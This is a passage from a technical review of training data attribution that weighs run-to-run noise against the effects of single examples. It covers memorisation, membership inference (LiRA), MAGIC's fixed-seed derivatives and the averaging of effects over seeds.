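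A value of 0.3 is still smaller than the noise between runs. Correctness is either 0 or 1 in each run, so if a share p of the runs are correct, the standard deviation over runs is √(p(1 − p)). Suppose that every run with the example gets it right, and so do 70% of the runs without it. The effect is 0.3, but the noise among the runs without the example is 0.46, and 70% of pairs of runs, one with the example and one without, would show no difference. When every run with the example gets it right, the effect exceeds this noise only if memorisation is above 0.5.

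### Effects on other inputs

The same 4,000 or 2,000 models also give the influence of each training example on each test example. Influence is defined in the same way as memorisation, except that the model classifies the test example rather than the training example. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test example of at least 0.15.

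| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in these pairs | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

These pairs are rare. CIFAR-100 has 5 million pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, and about one in 5,000 of them qualified. An earlier search on MNIST, which removed training examples directly, found none. Feldman and Zhang take this as a sign that the direct method needs too many training runs even on MNIST.

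Influences above 0.4 almost always came from pairs of images that were near duplicates or were photographed together. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and the images in those pairs usually looked very similar but did not come from the same set of photographs.

For most of the pairs, the effect is again smaller than the noise. If removing a training image lowers the share of correct runs from 70% to 30%, the influence is 0.4, and the noise is 0.46 both with and without the image. Any other two shares that differ by 0.4 or less give more noise than this on at least one side. The comparison slightly overstates the noise from random seeds, because part of the variation between these models comes from their different training subsets. Still, a typical pair in the table has a large effect compared with other pairs, and that effect would be hard to recognise from one run with the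 training image and one without it.

Feldman and Zhang checked the CIFAR-100 pairs by removing all of their training images and training 100 new models on the rest. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, with a standard deviation between runs of about 1.4 points. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and almost all of that drop came from the 888 images. Because the training images were removed together, the experiment confirms the effect of the pairs as a group but not the effect of each pair.

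They also tried a method that needs less computation. They trained one network on all the data, kept its internal representations fixed, and retrained only the last layer on each random subset. The last layer is a linear model, so its training is stable, but only 38 images reached a memorisation of 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed representations came from a network that had already trained on every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer did not remove its effect on them.

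### A test for whether an example was in the training data

Privacy researchers can directly compare an example's effect with the noise by using a membership inference attack. The attacker sees a trained model and an example and guesses whether the model was trained on that example. The attack can succeed only if training on the example changes the model's output by more than the output already varies between training runs.

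Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, turned this into a statistical test called the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on random subsets, so that each example is in half of them. For each model, the attacker takes the probability p that it gives to the example's correct label and computes

$$\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

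For a two-class classifier, φ is the margin. Carlini and colleagues use φ because it is roughly normally distributed across models, while the loss and the probability are not. The attacker fits one normal distribution, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, to the values of φ from models that trained on the example, and another, with mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out, to the values from models that did not. The attacker then computes φ for the model under attack and divides its likelihood under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second. A high ratio suggests that the model trained on the example.

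To describe how well the two distributions separate, Carlini and colleagues use

$$d=\frac{|\mu_{in}-\mu_{out}|}{\sigma_{in}+\sigma_{out}}$$

The numerator is the size of the example's expected effect on its own margin. If both distributions have the same spread, the denominator is twice the noise, so the effect is as large as the noise when d = 0.5. The shadow models differ in their data as well as their seeds, as in the subset experiments above, so their spread is, if anything, larger than the noise from seeds alone.

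The researchers used 256 shadow models for each dataset below. They trained a small GPT-2 model on WikiText-103, which consists of sentences from Wikipedia. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when half the examples are members of the training set, so random guessing gives 50%. The third column gives the share of members that the attack identifies when it wrongly labels only 0.1% of non-members as members. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the share expected at the measured balanced accuracy if every example had two equally wide normal distributions, separated by the same number of standard deviations for all examples.

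| Data | Balanced accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Expected if all examples separated equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.8% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.6% | 27.6% | 11% |
| WikiText-103 | 65.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack finds about ten times as many members as it would if all examples were equally separated, so separation must vary greatly between examples. The distributions overlap heavily for most examples and barely touch for a minority. Separation seems to vary less among the sentences in WikiText-103, although these comparisons are rough because the real distributions differ in width.

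An image is easiest to detect when the other training data would lead the model to a label other than the one the image was given. Carlini and colleagues also added 1,000 images at a time to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and computed d for each added image. For ordinary CIFAR-10 images, d was tightly concentrated around 0. It was somewhat higher for correctly labelled images of the same classes from another collection, and higher still for randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, which show objects of other classes. CIFAR-10 images with random labels had the highest values.

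An unusual example stands out only if the model also learns it during training. In a separate experiment with 1,024 models, Carlini and colleagues found some images that the networks predicted badly without training on them but fitted easily, and others that stayed hard to fit even after training. The loss distributions with and without an example are furthest apart when the loss is high without it and very low with it.

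LiRA is still the usual benchmark for attacks that rely on shadow models, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), LiRA's success was closely related to the ratio of test loss to training loss, as one would expect if training on an example changes the model's output on that example most when the model overfits. However, the ratio cannot identify which examples have large effects. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the attack found a hundred times as many members in some models as in others with the same gap between training and test accuracy.

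### Memorisation in language models

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied Feldman and Zhang's definition to text. They measured performance as the share of a document's tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. For each of three collections, they took about 2.1 million documents and trained 400 models of 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of the documents. So about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not.

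Unusual text scored highest, such as documents in capital letters, tables, lists and pages in several languages. An announcement printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a soup recipe scored 0.58. News reports about specific events scored in the middle, with a story about a suspended student in Texas at 0.28. Stock option notices that a website had generated from one template, changing only the company and the numbers, scored about 0.04. Removing one notice has little effect when the training set contains many others like it.

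The hardest documents also had low scores, because the models could not learn them even when trained on them. Many contained badly formatted text or foreign languages. Foreign-language text therefore appears at both ends of the scale, depending on whether the models learn it.

These scores are probably higher than they would be in ordinary language model training. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60 epochs to study memorisation, and the models began to overfit after about five. On news articles, the models correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in their own training documents and 31.1% in new ones, which implies an average score of about 0.16. The researchers note that modern language models usually make fewer passes through a massive training set.

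Training 400 copies of a large language model is not practical. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), by Lesci and colleagues, avoids retraining by averaging over examples. It compares how well a model at some checkpoint predicts a group of examples it trained on at a given time with how well it predicts examples it never trained on. The difference is an unbiased estimate of the group's average memorisation, provided that the two groups would have been equally easy to predict if the model had trained on neither. This works for groups chosen at random, but it cannot show which example within a group has a large effect. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) also looks for a measure that needs less computation. For comparison, it restates Zhang and colleagues' definition, which averages over both random subsets and training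 randomness.

### One person's data and another person's outcome

Outside these cases, single examples sometimes seem to change unrelated predictions. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* (2021), by Black and Fredrikson, studies how often a model's decision about one person depends on whether someone else was in the training data. Their measure for each person is the probability that the prediction for them changes when the training example most likely to change it is removed.

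In one experiment, a network trained on census data predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year. With a 39-year-old service worker in the training data, it predicted with 87% confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed graduate earned more than $50,000. Removing the worker reversed that prediction and changed 603 predictions in total. In a face-matching model, removing one image changed 12% of the predictions, although accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points.

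For their main results, Black and Fredrikson used five datasets. In most cases they trained 100 models per dataset, each with a different training example removed, and counted a person as affected if any of the removals changed the prediction. The share of people affected ranged from about 4% to about 77%. It was about 7% on a dataset of German loan applicants and 10% on the census data. The 77% comes from face matching, where the random selection of image pairs also varied between runs. With a fixed set of pairs, the share was still 69%.

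The runs all used the same initial weights, with the graphics processor's nondeterministic operations turned off, so except in the face matching, the change in the data caused the change in predictions. But runs that share a seed can still diverge, so the 603 changed predictions may have little to do with this particular man, and removing anyone else might have changed as many.

Taking the largest of 100 comparisons also makes the noise look bigger. If noise alone changes a person's prediction in one comparison out of 1,000, and the comparisons are independent, that person has about a 10% chance of counting as affected. If the rate is one in 100, the chance is 63%.

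As a control, Black and Fredrikson trained 100 models with different seeds on the same data and counted changed predictions the same way they had for the removals. The seed changed more predictions than the removals did on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and the German loan data, and fewer on the census data and a set of brain recordings. They describe the two effects as similar overall, which is about what we would expect if removing an example mostly acts like choosing a new seed. On the two datasets where removals changed more predictions, some of the difference could be a real effect of the missing examples.

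The share of people affected was about the same on Fashion-MNIST, the largest dataset, as on the German loan data, which had only 700 training examples. This also suggests that the changes did not come mostly from expected leave-one-out effects, which should have caused fewer changes on the larger dataset, although the two tasks differ in many other ways. In linear models, far fewer people were affected on every dataset except face matching, and on most datasets the only people affected were those whose predictions were already close to 50%.

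To separate the two explanations, one could remove the same service worker with many different seeds and check whether the graduate's prediction changes in the same direction more often than when someone else is removed. Black and Fredrikson repeated their experiments with three to five seeds, but they compared the total share of people affected. Their argument about fairness holds either way because, as they say, a loan decision that depends on a random seed is as arbitrary as one that depends on a stranger's data. The answer does matter for attribution, because it determines whether the change in the graduate's prediction can be attributed to the service worker's removal or only to the training run.

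### Pairs with little noise

Nguyen and colleagues tested every pairing of a training image with a test image in small datasets, and they also found some pairs whose effects were consistent across runs. These pairs were rare but appeared in most of their experiments. They were more common when the dataset was smaller and when all runs started from the same initial weights. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods only on such pairs, and not using attribution at all where there are none.

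An effect stands out when it is large compared with its variation. A low variance alone is not enough, because it may only mean that the model is very confident about the query, so that its loss hardly moves for any reason. Nguyen and colleagues report that retraining and most of the estimation methods roughly agree on which pairs of training example and query have a low variance, but disagree on which have low p-values. This makes the pairs that stand out hard to identify. Some pairs will also have low p-values by chance, so new runs should confirm them before anyone uses them as a ground truth.

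### What the exceptions have in common

The examples that stand out are usually rare or atypical, and their effect usually appears in the model's prediction on the example itself or on a very similar one. This fits the influence function, which is large when the prediction depends on weights that the other data barely constrain. For instance, a mislabelled photograph has a large effect on the model's prediction for that photograph, because no other image trains the model to give it that label.

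Near copies can therefore make an example's effect larger or smaller. A training image can have a large influence on a query that is a near copy of it, as in the CIFAR-100 pairs above 0.4. But when the training set itself contains many near copies, as with the stock option notices, removing one has a small effect because the others can replace it.

An example's effect is also more likely to stand out when the training set is small, so the subset experiments, which train on between a quarter and 70% of the data, probably give more exceptions than the full datasets would. Stable training helps by reducing the noise, but there is less evidence that this is enough to make effects stand out. It increased the number of low-noise pairs in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, but in Black and Fredrikson's experiments, it mostly just made every removal have a smaller effect on the linear models.

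### Why the largest measured effects are exaggerated

A researcher who removes many examples and reports the ones with the largest measured effects will usually overstate them. Each measurement is the true effect plus an error, and the largest measurements tend to be those whose errors happened to point in the same direction as the effect. If the true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, and the measurements have a standard error e, the average true effect behind a measured value x is

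$$x\cdot\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

When s = e, the true effect is on average half the measured one. The earlier illustration had noise of 0.1 between runs, true effects of about 0.001 and 50 runs per removal. If the average without any removal is known exactly, e is about 0.014, and a measured effect of 0.04 corresponds to a true effect of about 0.0002 on average. Even if no example had any effect, the largest of 50,000 measurements would typically be more than four standard errors from zero.

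Selection exaggerates effects less when a few examples have much larger effects than the rest, as memorised images do, because a very large measurement is then more likely to be real. Feldman and Zhang checked their list by running the selection twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 new models each time. The runs found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list was also in the other. Their threshold of 0.15 was at least six standard errors from zero, so noise alone would almost never exceed it, even among 5 million pairs. The pairs that appeared in only one list were therefore probably close to the threshold. A pair with a true influence of 0.14 and a standard error of 0.02 would pass about 31% of the time, with an average measured influence of 0.163 when it did.

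With a lower threshold of about 0.1, the two lists agreed much less, which Feldman and Zhang attributed mainly to the same bias. One way to avoid this bias is to choose the pairs with one set of models and measure their effects with another. The second set then gives an unbiased estimate for every pair on the list, including those chosen by luck.

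## Does fixing the seed give a well-defined ground truth?

If the same seed, data and machine always produce the same network, removing an example changes the output on a query by an exact amount. A single pair of runs measures this same-seed difference, so fixing the seed gives a well-defined ground truth for one model. But a method can predict that difference only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Another seed may also give a very different difference.

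### Taking the noise out of the error

The main case for a fixed seed comes from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*. Suppose a change to the training data turns D into D′, and a method predicts that the output on the query will then be f̂. Averaged over seeds, the squared error of this prediction has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\hat f - f(D', s))^2\big] = \big(\hat f - F(D')\big)^2 + \sigma^2$$

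Ilyas and Engstrom call the first part reducible, because a better method can shrink it, and the second part irreducible, because it is the noise between runs and stays the same whatever the method predicts. In the earlier illustration, σ was 0.1 and the expected effect was 0.001, so σ² is 0.01 and the squared effect is 0.000001. Even a perfect prediction of the average output would have a squared error ten thousand times the squared effect.

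They solve this by fixing the initial weights, the data order and every other source of randomness, so the output depends only on the data and the second part of the error is zero. They call this setting single-model data attribution. The aim is to predict how this specific model would have behaved with different training data, rather than how a newly trained model would behave on average.

Fixing the seed does not make the run-to-run variation disappear from the measured effect, though. If we split each output into its average and its noise term, the same-seed difference is

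$$f(D\setminus z, s) - f(D, s) = \delta + \big[\varepsilon(D\setminus z, s) - \varepsilon(D, s)\big]$$

With s fixed, the bracket is a constant that counts as part of the example's effect. If σ = 0.1 and paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, its typical size is about 0.045, or 45 times the expected effect δ. Whether this is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to know. K and Søgaard would accept it, since they consider an effect real even if it appears with only one seed.

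### Following one example through a run

Unrolled differentiation estimates the same-seed difference without retraining. It multiplies the loss on example z by a weight w, where w = 1 is normal training and w = 0 removes z, and calculates how the final network's parameters would change with w. For plain gradient descent with batches of size b, it tracks a vector r, the derivative of the parameters with respect to w.

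1. At the start r is zero, because the initial weights do not depend on the example.
2. At each step, the curvature of the loss on the current batch stretches or shrinks r.
3. If the batch contains z, the gradient of z adds a new push to r.
4. After the last step, the query's gradient turns r into a change in the query's loss.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,r_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\,[z \in B_t]$$

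where H_t is the matrix of second derivatives on batch B_t, and the last bracket is 1 if the batch contains z and 0 otherwise. Removing z lowers w from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in the query's loss is minus the product of the query's gradient and the final r. The factor I − ηH_t is the same one that makes two nearly identical runs move together or apart. If ηh is 0.1 in some direction, a push from z shrinks to 12% of its size over the next 20 steps. If ηh is −0.1, it grows to 6.7 times its size.

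*Distributional Training Data Attribution* uses this forward version, which needs no more memory for a long run than for a short one. It gives the effect of one example on any number of queries. To get the effects of all examples on one query, one can do the same calculation backwards, starting from the query's gradient at the end of training:

$$u_T = \nabla L(q, \theta_T), \qquad u_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,u_{t+1}$$

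The predicted effect of removing z is a sum over the steps t whose batch contains z. Each of these steps adds (η/b) times the dot product of u_{t+1} and the gradient of z at that step.

### What the exact calculation costs

The backward calculation needs the network's weights at every step, in reverse order, and storing all of them takes too much space. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solved this with an algorithm called REPLAY. It divides the run into segments, saves the state of training at the start of each, and recreates the other states by rerunning training from the nearest earlier saved point. It then divides each segment in the same way. If each division makes k parts, a run of T steps requires storing about k log_k T states and running training about 1 + log_k T times. For 10,000 steps and k = 10, that is about 40 states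 and five training runs. REPLAY works only if training is deterministic, because a rerun has to produce the same states as the original.

MAGIC applies REPLAY to the weights of the training examples. In practice it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it needs a separate backward calculation for each query. For a small network on CIFAR-10, one query takes 15 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, all 10,000 test images would take about 104 days.

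Ilyas and Engstrom compare MAGIC with two approximate methods. TRAK compares compressed gradients from several trained models, and EK-FAC is an influence function with an approximate Hessian. For a single CIFAR-10 query, both take 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC, but their running time hardly rises with the number of queries.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed for many queries. Differentiation is linear, so if the backward calculation starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients, it returns the same weighted sum of their effects. They measure a limited number of these sums and estimate each query's effects as the closest combination of them, which they find by running one additional forward calculation per sum. Their two versions of the method gave better estimates than the available alternatives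 for a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a language model with 92 million weights. The method saves computation when the queries have related effects, but it estimates MAGIC's derivatives, so it cannot predict the results of retraining better than those derivatives do.

### Accurate predictions for groups

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and repeated this for many random subsets. For each query, they computed the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses.

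| Training run | MAGIC | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model, on instructions | 0.97 | no better than chance |

MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude. The correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the actual changes fell as the share of data removed increased, up to 20%. The MAGIC paper attributes this to curvature, which makes a straight-line approximation less accurate further from the original dataset.

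These results are about groups, and 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images. High accuracy for groups does not guarantee it for single images. The effects of random groups of 500 vary about √500, or 22, times as much as the effects of single images. If we treat the rank correlation as a Pearson correlation, a score of 0.96 means the error is about 0.29 times the spread of the predicted group effects, or about 6.5 times the spread of single-image effects.

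How well this result carries over to single images depends on the source of the error. If the error comes from curvature, it shrinks quickly as the group gets smaller, and the correlation for single images would be above 0.96. If it comes from small irregular jumps that are as large when one image is removed as when 500 are, the correlation would be only about 0.15. The drop in accuracy for larger groups suggests that curvature causes at least some of the error, but a direct test would have to remove images one at a time.

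The earlier methods in the comparison, TRAK and EK-FAC, are usually meant to predict the average over seeds, but here they had to predict one seed's results, including the part specific to that run. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well they predict the expected effect.

### When an exact effect is unpredictable

MAGIC's exact derivative describes an infinitesimal change in an example's weight. If training is chaotic, that derivative may be largely unrelated to the result of removing the example.

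Suppose that, with the seed fixed, lowering one example's weight to 0.99 raises a query's loss by 0.02, lowering it to 0.98 reduces the loss by 0.03, and removing the example raises the loss by 0.01. Anyone who repeats the runs with and without the example will get the same effect of removal, 0.01, but the results for nearby weights do not help to predict it. Ilyas and Engstrom note that when training is not smooth, no method that adds up a separate contribution from each example can work well, which rules out almost every known method.

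The butterfly-effect experiments suggest that this can happen in ordinary training. A derivative is a good guide only if halving a change roughly halves its effect, but in Kwok and colleagues' runs, the final distance between two networks' weights hardly depended on the size of the initial perturbation. This does not prove that a query's loss also jumps, because the loss need not change in proportion to the distance between weights.

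*Distributional Training Data Attribution* argues against fixed-seed targets for the same reason. Influence functions and unrolled differentiation calculate a small shift from the trained weights, but retraining without an example can end in a completely different region of weight space, even with all the randomness fixed.

### Making training smooth

Engstrom and colleagues found that, for standard training, these derivatives were often infinite and generally not very useful. They therefore looked for training methods that respond smoothly to changes in the set-up, a property they call metasmoothness. Testing for it takes three training runs.

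1. Train on the original data, which gives final weights θ₀.
2. Change the data slightly in a random direction, by an amount h, and train again to get θ_h.
3. Change the data by 2h in the same direction and train again to get θ_2h.
4. For each weight in the network, check whether it moved in the same direction from θ₀ to θ_h as from θ_h to θ_2h.

The score is the average of the results, where agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1, and each weight counts in proportion to the size of its net movement from θ₀ to θ_2h. For example, if one weight moves by +0.2 and then +0.2 again, while another moves by +0.3 and then −0.1, their net movements are 0.4 and 0.2, so the score is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.6, or 0.33. A score of 1 means that every weight kept moving in its original direction.

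For a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, three changes consistently improved the score: making the network wider, putting batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using the batch's average and spread) before the activation functions instead of after them, and scaling down the network's final outputs. The smoothest networks were nearly as accurate as the best ones.

These tests changed the pixels of 1,000 training images, not the weights of examples in the loss, and they used one random direction and one step size. A good score therefore makes it more likely that a derivative can predict the effect of removing an example, but it does not establish this for any particular example.

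A smooth version of training also produces a different model. The training data may have different effects in a wider network with scaled outputs than in a network already trained in the usual way.

Ilyas and Engstrom suggest a simpler workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting weights as the starting point. They report that this makes the rest of training smooth. Their result fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks become much more stable within the first few hundred steps.

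However, the calculation then ignores the effect of data in those first steps. With batches of 128, 300 steps use 38,400 images, or about three quarters of CIFAR-10. In a run of many epochs, each image appears again later, so MAGIC misses only part of its effect. But if a language model is trained on each document only once, the documents in the first steps would get no score.

### Longer runs from scratch

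Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding independent test of MAGIC in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained language models from scratch on a mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic, and scored blocks of 512 tokens by their effect on the loss for held-out arithmetic problems.

For a model with 86 million weights trained for 30,518 steps, the backward calculation failed. The vector u grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the block scores were infinite or undefined. At 0.5% per step, u would grow by a factor of about 10⁶⁶ over the run, while the largest number the common 32-bit format can hold is about 3 × 10³⁸.

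Lee and colleagues then limited the size of u during the backward calculation, which kept the scores finite and left the trained model unchanged. But the scores were no longer exact derivatives, and their rank correlations with retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. Each figure comes from 12 random subsets, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero, but both are far below the values near 1 that MAGIC reached in its original tests.

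MAGIC worked much better over short windows. Lee and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint, trained for 100 more steps on new blocks, and calculated the effects of only those blocks. For a larger model with 152 million weights, the typical correlation with retraining was between 0.86 and 0.99 in four windows. Growth of 0.5% per step compounds to a factor of only about 1.6 over 100 steps, which may explain the difference. For the smaller model, the correlation was −0.08 in a 400-step window, but the batch size also changed, so it is unclear whether that or the number of steps caused the failure.

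A short window measures a narrower effect than removing an example from the whole run. It measures what would change if a block were missing from those 100 steps, in a model already trained on everything before them.

### How far apart can paired runs get?

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) derived upper bounds on how much one example can change a trained model. They call a training procedure uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the seed-averaged loss on any query by at most a small amount. Their proof gives a stronger result, because it bounds the average size of the difference between two runs that share a seed.

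The proof compares two runs on datasets that differ in one example. Both runs start from the same weights, draw examples in the same order, and use a single example at each step.

1. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. The distance between the two runs then grows by at most 2ηL, where L is the largest possible length of a gradient.
2. Otherwise, both runs use the same example, and the step multiplies the distance by at most a certain factor. For a convex loss and small enough steps, this factor is 1. For a strongly convex loss it is 1 − ηγ, where γ is the smallest curvature. For a non-convex loss it is 1 + ηβ, where β is the largest curvature in any direction.
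3. Adding up the expected growth over T steps and multiplying by L gives the limit on the change in loss.

| Loss | Step sizes | Largest average change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | constant, at most 1/β | 2L²/(γn) |
| Convex | at most 2/β | (2L²/n) × the sum of the step sizes |
| Non-convex, between 0 and 1 | non-increasing, at most c/t at step t | see below |

The strongly convex bound shrinks as 1/n however long training lasts. For a convex loss with a constant step size and a fixed number of epochs E, training takes En steps and the bound becomes 2L²ηE, which does not depend on n. This fits the earlier result for flat directions, where nothing reverses the change an example makes to the weights.

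In the non-convex case, the distance can grow at every step, so the proof needs another idea. The two runs are identical until the differing example first appears. With n examples, the probability that this happens within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. If it appears later, the step size has already fallen, which limits further growth. Choosing the best t₀ gives

$$\frac{1 + 1/(\beta c)}{n-1}\,\big(2cL^2\big)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}}\;T^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}}$$

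The usefulness of this limit depends heavily on the step sizes. With 50,000 examples and ten epochs, T is 500,000. If L and β are set to 1 for illustration, the limit is about 0.00017 for c = 0.1, 0.04 for c = 1, and 4.4 for c = 10. The last limit is useless because a loss between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1.

Step sizes in practice usually fall much more slowly than c/t, and a deep network can have very large curvature in some directions. The limit is therefore probably uninformative about the networks in the butterfly-effect experiments. It is also only an upper limit, so the runs may stay close even when it is large. Hardt and colleagues show that weight decay, dropout and limiting the size of gradients all lower it, which gives some theoretical support for changing the training procedure to make training smoother.

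### Removing one appearance

An even more specific target is the effect of removing an example from a single step of one run, as in the definition by Wang and colleagues. They call it trajectory-specific leave-one-out. They credit the idea to *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019), by Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, which removed the example from every batch of a run. If z appears at step t_s, and H_k is now the sum of the second derivatives over batch k, the estimated effect of removing that appearance is

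$$\eta_{t_s}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=t_s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_s})$$

This is one term of the backward calculation above, except that Wang and colleagues sum the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them. They proved that the approximation error stays bounded as training gets longer, even for a non-convex loss, if the learning rate is low enough and its maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The error may not be small, though.

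Unlike in the group experiments above, they also tested the estimates against real removals of single examples. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST with a fixed batch order. In one test they removed an example from only the last epoch. In the other they removed it from every epoch and added up the estimates for all its appearances. In both tests the estimates, which used an approximation of the curvature, had a high rank correlation with the measured effects, while influence functions had a very weak one. MNIST is an easy case, however, because training on handwritten digits was unusually stable in the spawning experiments.

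Wang and colleagues then estimated these effects for Pythia-410M, a language model, trained on a small part of a large text collection. After adjusting for the learning rate, the average effect of a batch on the final model was very high at the start of training, low for a long middle period, and gradually higher towards the end. They attribute the high early effect to large gradients, and the rise near the end to later data having less time to overwrite a batch's effect. The estimates treat the optimiser Adam as plain gradient descent, so they are less certain than measurements from retraining. If they are right, the first few hundred steps, which the MAGIC workaround leaves out, may contain some of the most influential appearances.

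An example's position in the training order can determine whether it has the largest estimated effect on a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues used a training text about a military video game as the query for a GPT-2 model trained for three epochs. After the first epoch, a text about war history had a larger estimated effect than the query's own copy, because the copy had appeared in the middle period, when effects were low. After the second and third epochs, the copy had the largest estimated effect.

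### What counts as the same seed?

A fixed seed defines the run with the example, but the researcher still has to decide how to define the run without it. Deleting the example from the dataset shifts the batches of all the others, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* gives this as another objection to fixed-seed targets.

Setting the example's loss to zero avoids this, but there are two ways to do it. Let ḡ be the average gradient of the full batch and g_z the gradient of z. The definition in the 2019 paper by Hara and colleagues keeps dividing by the original batch size b, and the average gradient changes by

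$$-\frac{g_z}{b}$$

If one instead averages over the remaining b − 1 examples, the change is

$$\frac{\bar g - g_z}{b-1}$$

In the second version, the remaining examples in the batch also count for more, as if their average had taken the removed example's place. Each counts 14% more in a batch of eight, but only 0.8% more in a batch of 128. The two versions can therefore give different effects for the same example and seed, especially with small batches.

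With batch normalisation, an image whose loss is set to zero may still pass through the network with its batch and affect the averages used to rescale the other images. Removing it completely would also mean leaving it out of these averages.

If training uses nondeterministic GPU operations, the seed does not fully determine the model, so the difference between same-seed runs with and without the example has no single exact value. Different hardware or library versions may also produce different models from the same seed, even if each set-up is deterministic.

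### The question that a fixed seed answers

A fixed-seed target is the difference that removing one example would have made to a particular model if everything else about the run had stayed the same. Asking about this difference makes sense for a model that already exists, for instance if an author wants to know whether a text affected something the model wrote. Measuring it by retraining requires the initial weights, the data order and a set-up that can reproduce the run exactly, in addition to the finished model.

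A fixed-seed answer may not help a developer decide whether to keep an example for the next model, because the next run will probably have a different seed, and perhaps a different batch size or optimiser. Lee and colleagues compared MAGIC's rankings of the same text blocks across runs that differed in these ways. The rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. The rankings could predict retraining well within one run but be almost useless for another. Broader patterns, such as which types of arithmetic data had the most extreme scores, did carry over.

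Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect method for single models would also give the average effect, if one applied it to many seeds and averaged the results. But we could predict the average perfectly and still not know what an example did to one particular model.

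## Does averaging over seeds give a better ground truth?

An average over seeds is a better ground truth than a single seed for questions about future training runs. It does not depend on the luck of one run, and a method can sometimes predict it even when individual runs are unpredictable. It is less useful for questions about one existing model. The average can also miss the effect of an example that mainly changes how much the runs differ, so some researchers compare the whole distribution of outputs instead.

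### The expected leave-one-out effect

Below, δ_z = F(D∖z) − F(D) is the expected leave-one-out effect of example z. It does not depend on how runs with and without z are paired, which avoids one problem of fixed-seed targets. If deleting z shifts all later examples into different batches, that only gives another random data order, and the average already includes every order.

K and Søgaard proposed averaging influence scores in 2021. They see an example's effect as dependent on the state of the model, so they average it over the weights that training is likely to reach. They also argued that someone searching for mislabelled data wants to find examples that would harm other models too, not only the one at hand. They averaged estimates such as TracIn, whereas the expected leave-one-out effect averages the results of retraining. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted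 Decision Trees* (2022), which concerns models that add up many small decision trees, similarly notes in a footnote that if training is random, one has to retrain several times to compute the expected change in loss.

K and Søgaard note that TracIn already averages in this way, using the checkpoints of one run as its sample of weights. But those checkpoints share their initial weights and early batches, so they may not represent what a new seed would produce.

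### What to average over

Two researchers can both measure an expected effect and get different numbers, because the definition leaves several choices open. One is which sources of randomness to include. If a stands for the initial weights and b for everything else that the seed controls, a researcher can fix a and average only over b:

$$\delta_z(a) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[f(D\setminus z, a, b) - f(D, a, b)\big]$$

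Averaging δ_z(a) over all a gives δ_z again. For a developer who will fine-tune the same pre-trained model several times, δ_z(a) is more useful because the next run will start from the same weights. Someone who trains from scratch needs δ_z, which also averages over a.

Hyperparameters such as batch size are harder to handle because they have no natural distribution to average over. K and Søgaard found that changing only the batch size altered leave-one-out scores about as much as changing the data order did. But their scores came from single runs, so noise alone could explain the differences. Testing whether the expected effects depend on batch size would require averaging over many seeds at each batch size and comparing the averages.

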